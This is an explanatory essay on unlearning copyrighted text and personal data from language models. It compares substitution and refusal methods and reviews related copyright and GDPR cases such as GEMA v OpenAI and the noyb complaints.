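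The choice of forget set affects whether a model loses the text of a book or its knowledge of the plot. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compared excerpts from the Harry Potter novels with synthetic textbook-style chapters about them. The synthetic chapters worked better for removing knowledge of the series, which helps developers who don't have the books or the right to copy them. But unlearning chapters that summarize the plot makes the model forget the plot, so they are a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to retain it.

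### Lyrics and other shared text

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested the same distinction on many more works. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts. They gave a model 100 characters from a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. They used separate questions to test the model on facts from the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep.

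For each model, they chose 50 works to suppress. The table gives averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights when the forget set contained every test passage from those works. SimNPO is a variant of NPO. UNDIAL trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions, so it is the closest of the three methods to generic substitution.

| | Fall in extractable passages, chosen works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Change in questions about the works | Change in general tests |
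|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 100% | 85% | −9.6 points | −5.1 points |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 84% | −2.6 points | +0.1 points |
| RMU | 68% | 66% | −1.2 points | −5.9 points |

UNDIAL came closest to removing the text while keeping the facts. But the question score seems to cover the whole collection, so the loss of facts may have been larger for the 50 chosen works.

None of the methods was selective. Suppressing 50 works also stopped the models from reproducing most of the others. This might not matter to a developer who doesn't want the model to recite any modern lyrics. But most of the 50 books are old works from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly out-of-copyright texts, and people have good reasons to want exact quotations from those.

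Part of the difficulty is that song lyrics also appear in other texts. Jha and colleagues found lines from *Never Gonna Give You Up* in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Songs can also quote older works. *Red Terror* by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so those words were in the training data before the song was recorded. A developer who searches only for official lyrics will therefore miss many copies, but training against every match would also mean training against the poem.

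The drop in extractable text was hard to predict from the forget set alone. With the same passages from one search method, extractable text fell by an average of 10.5 percent under SimNPO and 98.2 percent under UNDIAL across the three models. A developer therefore has to test the forget set and the training method together.

It may be easier to keep works separate from the beginning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a billion weights trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. The researchers labeled the books as a separate source and gave them their own component, called a sink, that they could turn on or off. With the sink on, the model continued the first sentence of the series with mentions of Hogwarts and Dudley. This method could avoid the need for substitutes, but it can't help with a finished model because the developer has to label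 the sources before training.

### The same story under other names

Stopping exact copies may not be enough for a novelist who objects to imitation. The Harry Potter dictionary replaces "Slytherin" with "Serpent House", but the altered books still have a boarding school with four houses and an orphan who learns magic. Since the new labels come from this altered text, the model may learn to tell a similar story with different names. One published completion hints at this, as the trained model generated "Magic Express" where the original model generated the name of the Knight Bus, which picks up stranded wizards.

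In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) developed a test for this kind of resemblance. A language model compares two passages on features such as narrative voice, characters, plot and setting, and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on translated passages from historical Dutch literature. Its average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00, and its average content score from 0.21 to 0.99, on the English versions of the works it would later have to unlearn.

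They then applied NPO, which greatly reduced the similarity but left detectable traces of style. These traces are hard to interpret because the untrained model already scored above zero and the prompts included character names and events from the books. Scharrenberg and Sun stress that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. They didn't test substitution. The same experiment would be especially useful for testing the dictionary method, since a model could score near zero for familiar names and still score high for plot.

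### What readers should get instead

After training, Llama-2 answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by calling him "a British actor, writer, and director". This presents a fictional character as a real person. Most adults would spot the mistake, but a student or critic asking about a minor character in a less famous novel might not notice a similar one.

This tendency to invent comes partly from Llama-2, which often makes up an answer when asked about a name it doesn't know. In a blog post also titled *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich attribute it to Llama-2 and not to their method. But their method seems to contribute too, because the model answered this question correctly before they trained it, and the labels reward a fluent continuation, never an admission of ignorance. Gu and colleagues cite this method when they rule out substitution as dishonest.

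The blog post also acknowledges that the model may lose general knowledge about the series, such as the information on Wikipedia, and suggests retraining the model on it. Retraining could correct the answer about the actor, but it could also bring back some of the plot, so the developer would have to repeat the tests for copied text.

It is simpler not to remove the public facts in the first place. The replies below are illustrations for *Lanterns at Corve*.

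| Request | Generic substitute | Reply that keeps public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ida Voss? | "She is a Danish politician." | "She is the glassblower in the novel *Lanterns at Corve*." |
| What happens in chapter three? | An invented event | A short summary in new words |
| What is the first sentence of the novel? | An invented sentence | "I can't quote the novel, but it opens with Ida and her brother in Corve." |
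| Write a story about a glassblower on an island. | A new story | A new story |

The third request is also a problem for methods that replace only the words. A model trained with *Obliviate* may start the sentence correctly and then continue with different text, so a critic could quote something the novelist never wrote. The same could happen to a singer who asks for the second verse of a song. When someone explicitly asks for a quotation, the model should say it can't give one.

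Substitution works best when the user isn't asking what the original says. If a user's own story resembles a passage from the novel, the model can continue it with other words without misleading anyone. For requests to quote the novel, a developer can instead train the model to refuse and offer a summary. Neither approach satisfies a novelist who wants the whole book removed from the model, including the plot and anything stored in the weights. Whether she can demand that is a legal question.

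## What copyright law asks to be removed

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. The novelist who wrote *Lanterns at Corve* therefore has a strong objection to a model that reproduces her chapters, but a weak one to a model that can identify Ida Voss as a glassblower. A developer who removes the whole plot from a model may do more than the law requires. If the model gets the plot wrong but can still reproduce pages of the book, the developer may have done too little.

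### Wording, facts and characters

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company runs Hungarian websites and objects to how Google's chatbot Gemini uses the company's news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) quotes his view that copyright protects only the way an article expresses facts, not the "mere facts" themselves.

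*AI And Copyright* (2026), by the law firm Hannes Snellman, describes Szpunar's test for an infringing answer. The system must have copied the article, and the article's form of expression must still be recognizable in the answer, to the point that a user no longer needs to read the original. A few shared words aren't enough, but rewording isn't a complete defense, because language models paraphrase so easily. Szpunar thought the answer in this case probably didn't infringe. His opinion doesn't bind the court and concerns a special right of press publishers, but he based the test on the one the court normally uses for infringement.

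Facts are harder to separate from expression in fiction, because the author invented them. In 1998, a US appeals court held that a quiz book with 643 questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, because the show's writers had created the "facts" it tested. A model that summarizes *Lanterns at Corve* in three sentences carries little risk of infringement, but the risk is higher if it can retell every scene in order, even without repeating a sentence of the original.

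Some legal systems also protect characters. US courts protect a character who is distinctive enough, and in 2022 an English court held that copyright protected Del Boy, a market trader in the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*. Ida's trade alone is unlikely to make her distinctive enough, but her trade, history and manner of speaking together might. Protection is easier to establish for drawings. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) reports that Axel Scheffler, who drew the monster in the children's book *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI companies over generated images of it. According to the article, there is likely to be little dispute that UK copyright covers his illustrations.

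### How much of a book a model holds

Before removing a book's text, a developer should find out whether the model has memorized it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. In more than 3,000 experiments, they found that most models hadn't memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. One exception was the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which had memorized the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could recover almost all of the text.

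A famous novel and an obscure one therefore need different treatment. For *Lanterns at Corve*, the test might show that there is no text to remove. Training the model on substitutes would then have all the drawbacks of substitution and little legal benefit.

Jha and colleagues set their threshold for extractable text at a one in a thousand chance of an exact continuation. The table shows the corresponding probability per token for a passage of 100 characters, about 25 tokens of English.

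| Average probability per token | Chance of all 25 tokens |
|---|---|
| 99% | 78% |
| 76% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | about 3 in a billion billion |

A passage that appears even once in a thousand attempts is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless it is a stock phrase or a list with an obvious order.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models, but evidence in a Munich lawsuit showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced large parts of German song lyrics when users simply asked for them. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the court noted that the token probabilities of memorized text were often close to 100 percent.

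### Whether the model is itself a copy

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought the Munich case. It asked the court to count the lyrics held inside the models as copies, in addition to the lyrics shown to users. The Munich Regional Court agreed on 11 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model holds a song as numerical probabilities. GEMA didn't have to identify the weights responsible. It was enough that the model could generate the lyrics in recognizable form.

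OpenAI relied on a European exception that allows copying works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted this argument for the preparation of training data but not for the memorized lyrics. Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), interprets the judgment as allowing training that doesn't lead to memorization. On that reading, a developer has to deal with only the memorized passages, not everything the model learned from a book.

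OpenAI has appealed, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The company argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). In July 2026, the Munich judges who had ruled against OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the music generator Suno. They found that Suno infringed the rights in six songs, partly through memorization in the model, according to Conventus Law. Suno can also appeal.

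The High Court of England and Wales had reached a different result a week before the OpenAI judgment. The picture agency Getty Images argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that its developer, Stability AI, had brought into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, finding that the weights don't store Getty's pictures and are only the product of learned patterns (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the rule, a model infringes only if it contains an actual copy of a work. Getty argues that this isn't necessary, and Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on this point. The case went before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

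The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. Smith found that Stable Diffusion didn't store the pictures, whereas the Munich judges were considering a model that output the lyrics. If an English judge accepted that Llama 3.1 stores a novel, that model could be an infringing copy under Smith's rule. But a judge might instead apply Smith's description of weights to text and find that no model stores anything.

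Critics think the Munich judges misunderstood the technology. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that they mistook a side effect of training for copying. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that developers clearly make copies when they collect and prepare texts, but that this stage is separate from the trained model. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the model also contains a copy, since a compressed file is still a copy even though it is unreadable until a program decodes it. The critics have a stronger case when a model produces only fragments, or produces them rarely.

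The European Court of Justice may leave the question open. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised it not to answer the questions about training, because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on these points are provisional. He thinks the text-mining exception generally covers training if the developer had lawful access and the owner hadn't opted out. The judges should rule within months.

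The largest settlement in the United States was over how a developer obtained its books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had stored over 7 million pirated books, and it settled for $1.5 billion, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete its models or make them forget any book.

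### Stopping verbatim output

A copyright owner who only wants a model to stop reciting a work may not need any change to the weights. Getty says it dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs because Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* casts doubt on how much of a victory this was, since the block covered a limited number of prompts. The Munich judges made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests combining output filters, internal guidelines, licenses and retraining in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

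Substitution can also meet this demand. Suppose a model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 99 percent, and training with *Obliviate* lowers four of these probabilities to 1 percent. The chance of an exact copy then falls from 78 percent to about 8 in a billion.

However, a substitute may keep most of the original's words, and one that stays close to the original can itself infringe. In the Munich case, the judges held that it made no difference that ChatGPT had invented parts of some lyrics, because the songs were still identifiable and most of the changes were in the opening or closing lines. In the later case, the court barred Suno output that closely imitates the six songs, as The Munich Eye reports in *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.

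Suppose *Lanterns at Corve* contains the sentence "She lowered the pipe into the furnace and turned it until the glass ran like honey." The table shows four possible substitutes for it. The last column estimates the risk if the model made the same kind of substitution throughout a whole chapter.

| Substitute | What it keeps | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| "She lowered the pipe into the fire and turned it until the metal ran like honey." | Nearly all the wording | High |
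| "The pipe went down into the fire, and she rolled it until the glass flowed like syrup." | The images and their order | Uncertain |
| "Ida melts glass in a furnace." | A fact from the story | Low |
| "She tied up the boat and went to find her brother." | Only the characters | Low, unless the characters are protected |

The first substitute also shows a weakness in the usual tests. It shares 14 of its 16 words with the original but never more than six in a row, so a test that measures only the longest shared run would miss most of the copying. The published results for *Obliviate* measure such runs, so they don't rule out a close imitation. Each changed word tends to lead the model further from the original, but a developer should still measure the total overlap and have someone compare the output with the book.

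According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, Szpunar considers a provider responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible measures against it. Occasional accidental infringement wouldn't by itself make the provider responsible. A provider whose model infringes once in many thousands of replies would then be in a much better position than one whose model recites a song whenever someone asks.

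A looser substitute avoids copying but may attribute words to the author that they didn't write. GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The Munich court dismissed this claim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), but one decision about nine songwriters doesn't show that such attribution is lawful everywhere.

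### Stopping recognizable characters

When an owner objects to the use of a character, changing the names isn't enough. If the law protects the character at all, it protects a combination of traits. A glassblower called Mara with Ida's history, temper and quarrel with her brother is still recognizably Ida. A replacement dictionary like the one for Harry Potter is therefore a weak remedy.

Substitution could work if the new answers also changed the traits. For example, the developer could train the model so that when a user asks for an adventure about a glassblower on an island, it writes about someone with a different past and different relationships. The developer would have to test the stories for resemblance in plot and personality as well as names.

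If a user asks for a new story about Ida Voss herself, a story about a harbor pilot with that name would avoid most of the protected traits but wouldn't be what the user asked for. Declining, or offering to write about a new character, would be clearer. The model doesn't have to forget who Ida is, since a reply that only identifies her doesn't use her in a new work.

### Destroying the copy

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and to stop reproducing them, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Substitution seems unable to satisfy such an order, because it suppresses the lyrics without removing them.

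But the court found that the model contained the songs because it could generate them in response to simple requests. If substitution made that impossible, a developer could argue that the model no longer contained a copy in this sense. The argument would be weaker if the lyrics returned after a little further training, or if an unusual prompt still produced them. The decision doesn't settle how hard a text must be to recover before it stops counting as stored. To make this argument, a developer would need much stronger tests than a list of direct questions.

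If Smith's view of weights prevails in England, there may be no copy to destroy. If Getty wins, where the model is stored could matter more than what it contains. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version brought the weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. The German order also covers only storage in Germany. A company might therefore comply with part of such a ruling by moving its servers, without removing anything from the model.

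None of these rulings clearly entitles a copyright owner to proof that nothing from the book influences the model. Only retraining the model without the book and all quotations from it would come close to providing it. A developer may still owe damages for the original copying, since no later change to the model undoes it.

Substitution can also create new copies of the book. The developer usually needs the book's text for the forget set, and the Harry Potter method also needs a reinforced model. Under the Munich reasoning, the reinforced model could infringe more seriously than the original. The text-mining exception may not help, because an author who wants her book removed has probably opted out. The developer should therefore get her permission before using the book to remove it, and delete the text and the reinforced model afterward.

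## Personal information

Replacing a fact about a real person with an invented one may be unlawful, even though the same method can stop a model from infringing a novel's copyright. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and it also requires companies to keep data about them accurate. An invented answer may help a company meet an erasure request but violate the accuracy requirement.

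Suppose a piano tuner named Jonas Wick discovers that a chatbot gives his private phone number to anyone who asks. The model learned the number from an old choir newsletter. Wick asks the developer to remove the number.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Article 16 lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about themselves, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure.

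Each of these duties has limits. "Every reasonable step" doesn't require perfection, and accuracy depends on the data's purpose, so an age rounded to the nearest ten years may be accurate enough for a survey but not for a passport.

Correction doesn't help Wick, because the number is right. To have it erased, he needs one of six grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, lists them in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026): the company no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, the person successfully objects, the company used the data unlawfully, another law requires erasure, or the company collected the data from a child through an online service.

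Wick's best option is probably to object, since he never gave any consent that he could withdraw. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI told Italy's privacy regulator that it trains its models on the basis of "legitimate interest". This allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, which it seems unlikely to have for giving out a piano tuner's private number.

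A company can still refuse erasure under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. The first matters most for a chatbot, mainly when the person is well known.

The EDPB report also describes a shortcut that resembles substitution. In 2025, 764 organizations answered questions from 32 regulators about how they handle erasure requests. Some had anonymized the data instead of deleting it, but so weakly that it might still be linked to the person. A developer who trains a model to give a different number, but leaves the old one easy to recover, could face the same criticism.

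### Whether an invented answer is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition doesn't require the information to be true. If it excluded false statements, the right to correction would make little sense.

Suppose the developer trains the model to give a different number for Wick. The new answer makes a false claim about an identifiable person, so it is inaccurate personal data. The developer can hardly argue that she took every reasonable step to avoid the error, because she introduced it deliberately. In this respect, substitution is harder to defend than a hallucination, which nobody intended.

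Under this argument, Wick could also use Article 16 to demand that the developer correct the false number, but a correction would put back the one he wanted removed. The developer can respect both rights only by having the model give no number.

A sentence can arguably contain a person's name without being a claim about that person. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen suggests that whether a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. By that test, a story in which Wick tunes a piano on the moon probably would not count as personal data, but a realistic telephone number would. This helps a developer who uses an obvious placeholder or a clear label, but not one who wants the substitute to be convincing.

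Another objection is that the accuracy a system needs depends on what people use it for. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes this view to provisional guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office. A tool built only for creative writing doesn't need strict accuracy. But people use a general chatbot both to write stories and to look things up, and someone who asks for Wick's phone number wants to call him.

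No published decision by a regulator or court appears to have applied the argument to deliberate substitution. The closest precedent is an order that the Italian regulator issued in April 2023, after temporarily banning ChatGPT. It required OpenAI to give people a way to correct inaccurate personal data that the chatbot generated. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data. The order therefore treated a false generated statement as inaccurate personal data, and the remedies it allowed didn't include replacing one false statement with another.

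OpenAI responded that people could use a form to object or ask for erasure. It was still researching correction, but people could submit correction requests by email or through the same form.

### Why the Italian fine settles little

In November 2024 the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Inaccurate answers had been among the regulator's first concerns, but it found violations in other areas, such as the legal basis for training, the information OpenAI gave people, and age checks.

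The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Italian regulator's whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the European Union deals mainly with the regulator of that country, known as its lead regulator. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, about nine months before the Italian decision. The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge disagreed and ruled that an open case has to move to the new lead regulator unless a final decision comes first.

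OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including several disputing that it had broken the law. The judge didn't need to decide them, so the ruling doesn't clear OpenAI or address accuracy. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning on jurisdiction and warns of a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT launched. The decision against OpenAI had been the only final one in Europe about that period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

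Developers therefore have guidance and open complaints, but no ruling to follow. Even so, the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that OpenAI responded to the Italian ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice and giving people a way to opt out of having their data used for training.

### A wrong birth date

The most useful open cases are two complaints by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. The first, from April 2024, concerns an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

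Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to the complaint, as reported in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024), OpenAI replied that it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about him. It argued that this would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to information, since Schrems is a public figure. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose what data it held about him.

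OpenAI's answer is understandable if the only tool is a filter that looks for a name, because such a filter can't easily distinguish a question about Schrems's birthday from one about his lawsuits. Further training could be more selective, because the developer can train the model on questions about the birthday alone, but the developer would have to test many wordings. When Singh and colleagues applied standard refusal training to public figures, the model could still give most of the answers it was meant to forget if someone rephrased the question.

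If the developer knows the right date, she can train the model to give it, as Article 16 requires. This is also substitution, and the training is much the same, but it replaces a false answer with a true one. The legal problem with substitution is therefore the invented content. However, a person who wants a false detail corrected has to supply the true one, and may not want a chatbot to repeat it.

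A simpler answer in that situation is for the model to say that it lacks the information. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, noyb criticizes the chatbot for repeatedly giving a wrong birthday for Schrems instead of telling users that it didn't have the data. Admitting that it didn't know would have met this part of the complaint without revealing his real birthday.

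The Austrian regulator tried to settle noyb's complaint, then concluded that the case wasn't for Austria alone to handle. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator received it in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending about 19 months after noyb filed it.

### An invented murder conviction

The second complaint concerns a Norwegian man with no public role. According to noyb (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. He has never faced a criminal charge. The answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one.

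These true details make the false ones worse, because a neighbor can recognize the man from them and is more likely to believe the rest. A carefully written substitute would also mix true and false details, because the developer changes one fact and keeps the others consistent with the person's real life, though the lie would be less terrible.

The man complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb then asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. noyb also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

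Erasure methods don't suit this case well. The murder story probably wasn't in the training data, so there is no passage about it to put in a forget set. The developer could make this one story less likely, but the model might generate another false one. The developer instead has to train the model to respond that it has no reliable information when someone asks about a person barely covered in its training data.

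Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that ChatGPT gave a neutral answer when journalists later asked it the same question. It mentioned people with a similar name who had business interests in Norway, and said it was unclear whether they were the same person. This answer is far less harmful, but a user could still confuse the man with a stranger.

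The Irish regulator has led this case too since June 2025, according to noyb's log, and Jansen reported in October 2026 that the regulator was still handling it. Its decision could show whether a false answer about a private person violates Article 5(1)(d), and whether a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is enough of a defense. But the ruling would concern an accidental falsehood, and a deliberate substitute would also raise the question of intent.

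### Rights over replies and rights over models

Regulators disagree about whether a request like Wick's covers only the chatbot's output or also the model itself. If it covers only the output, a filter or a refusal could satisfy it. If it also covers the model, the developer may have to show that the number is gone from the weights.

Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model contains no personal data. According to Christakis's summary, the regulator reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into abstract numerical relationships that no longer refer to a particular person, and that the model generates each reply instead of looking it up. Researchers can sometimes extract personal details, but the regulator argued that this usually takes more skill and effort than the law requires regulators to consider. It concluded that people can demand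 correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself.

Critics answer that if a model can output a personal detail, it must contain that detail. Their example is Donald Trump's date of birth, which appears on so many web pages that a model can hardly fail to learn it. The argument about effort is also weak for Wick, since anyone can get his number by asking. Hamburg's position is stronger for details that a model produces only by chance or after an elaborate attack. According to Christakis, French and German federal regulators seem to prefer deciding case by case.

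The EDPB took a similar position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain people's data from it, either by deliberate extraction or through ordinary questions. The EDPB also suggests letting people report memorized data so that developers can consider unlearning it. If a company developed a model unlawfully, regulators may in serious cases order it to delete the model.

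California has gone further in one respect, because AB 1008, a law in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". But the state's right to deletion applies to information that a business collected from the person, so it may not cover a number taken from a newsletter. Californians have a separate right to have inaccurate information corrected.

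| | Does the model contain Wick's number? | What would the developer have to achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg regulator | No | Keep the number out of replies |
| EDPB opinion | Yes, unless the chance of obtaining it is insignificant | Make it very hard to obtain, even with special prompts |
| California law | Yes, if the system can output it | Make the system unable to output it |

The first standard is the easiest to meet, but none of the three gives the developer a reason to invent a number. Even in Hamburg's view, which is the most favorable to developers, the duty of accuracy applies to replies, and the false number would appear in a reply.

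The decisions of Ireland's Data Protection Commission will matter most for OpenAI, but its published guidance doesn't settle the question. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of the Commission's work on AI, has sections on the right to object and on limiting the amount of data, but none devoted to accuracy, correction or erasure.

### Four replies about one telephone number

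Suppose the developer agrees to Wick's request and considers four replies to "What is Jonas Wick's phone number?"

| Reply | Does it make a false claim about Wick? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic number | Yes | A stranger may get his calls |
| "[number removed]" | No | It reveals that someone removed it |
| "He's probably in the local business directory." | Perhaps | It is a guess, and may help people find him |
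| "I don't have a phone number for him." | No, if the number is really gone | It may hide knowledge that the model still has |

The realistic number is the worst choice because it can harm someone unconnected to the request. If people already use 60 percent of the seven-digit numbers in Wick's area, a random substitute has a 60 percent chance of belonging to someone. AltPO, the method of Mekala and colleagues, worked best with five alternative answers per question. With five random numbers, the chance that at least one belongs to a stranger is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. Training on a single number isn't much better, since all the calls meant for Wick would go to the same person.

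The developer could choose a number that telephone authorities reserve for films and television, such as 555-0123 in North America. Nobody would get unwanted calls, but the reply would still be false. An American might recognize the number as fictional, but someone from another country might call it and conclude that Wick has moved. If the substitute keeps the real area code, a stalker could also learn which region Wick lives in.

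A bracketed placeholder is more honest because nobody could take it for a number. It wouldn't look like a factual claim about Wick by the test Jansen describes. However, like a special refusal message, it reveals that something was removed, which might encourage a debt collector or a former partner to keep looking. Software may also mishandle it, for instance by copying it into an address book as if it were real.

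A generic answer is difficult to define, because there is no likely guess for seven digits. A model trained without the newsletter would either produce random digits, which amounts to giving a realistic number, or say that it doesn't know. The developer can write something vaguer, such as a suggestion to try a business directory, but this may be wrong and could lead people to the detail that Wick wants to keep private.

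"I don't have a phone number for him" is therefore the best of the four. If the model answers this way about every private person, the reply doesn't reveal Wick's request, and the developer needn't keep a list of people who asked for removal. But a customer might want the number of a plumber who advertises it. The model could make an exception for numbers that businesses publish for customers, but Wick may use one phone for work and home.

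### Checking that the number is gone

The model also needs to have lost the number to a reasonable degree. Otherwise the reply is untrue, and under the EDPB's opinion the developer may still hold personal data.

A telephone number is easier to test than most knowledge, because the developer can list every possible answer. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. The developer ranks all possible numbers by the probability that the model gives them after "Jonas Wick's number is", and calculates

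exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

With ten million possible numbers, the results are as follows.

| Rank of Wick's real number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1st | 23.3 |
| 2nd | 22.3 |
| 100th | 16.6 |
| 5,000,000th | 1.0 |

Suppose the developer trains the model on one invented number, which becomes the most probable answer while the real number drops to second. An ordinary user now sees only the invented number, but exposure has fallen by just one point, and anyone who can see the probabilities will find the real number on the second try. Mekala and colleagues found that old answers survived in this way when they trained only on new ones. Refusal training has the same weakness, so the developer should calculate exposure whichever reply she chooses.

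It also helps to calculate exposure first. If the true number starts near the middle of the ranking, the model never learned it, and any number it gave was a guess. Unlearning would achieve nothing, and the developer should instead train the model to stop guessing.

### Replacing one name with many

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Yujian Liu and colleagues, 2024) develops a form of generic substitution for named people. The goal is to make a model forget one person without forgetting everything else in the documents that mention that person. If a page about a poet also describes the city of Bergen, the model should keep what it knows about Bergen.

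Their method extends the one that Eldan and Russinovich used on the Harry Potter books, and has four steps.

1. Replace the person's name in a passage with another name.
2. Record what the original model predicts for the following words.
3. Repeat this with several names, restore the original name in the predictions where needed, and average the results.
4. Train the model to give those averaged predictions when it sees the original name.

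The table shows how this might work for Elin Sund, the imaginary poet from Bergen. It gives invented probabilities for the word after "was born in".

| Name in the passage | Bergen | Oslo | London | Madrid | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elin Sund, before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A second Norwegian name | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| An English name | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
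| A Spanish name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average of the three replacements | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The average no longer favors Bergen or any other city. This is closer to real ignorance than a counterfactual substitute, which would teach the model that Sund came from Lima. It also avoids the work of writing a consistent false biography. But if all the names were Norwegian, the model would keep predicting Norwegian cities, which might be close enough to identify her.

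Yujian Liu and colleagues argue that a model should also avoid making up facts about the forgotten person, and should withstand attempts to trick it into revealing the facts it was trained to forget. They report competitive results on all of their criteria. But the method doesn't directly train the model to respond that it doesn't know. A model that spreads its probability over many cities still has to pick one if it answers in a full sentence. It may therefore name the wrong city as Sund's birthplace, which would be inaccurate personal data if she were real.

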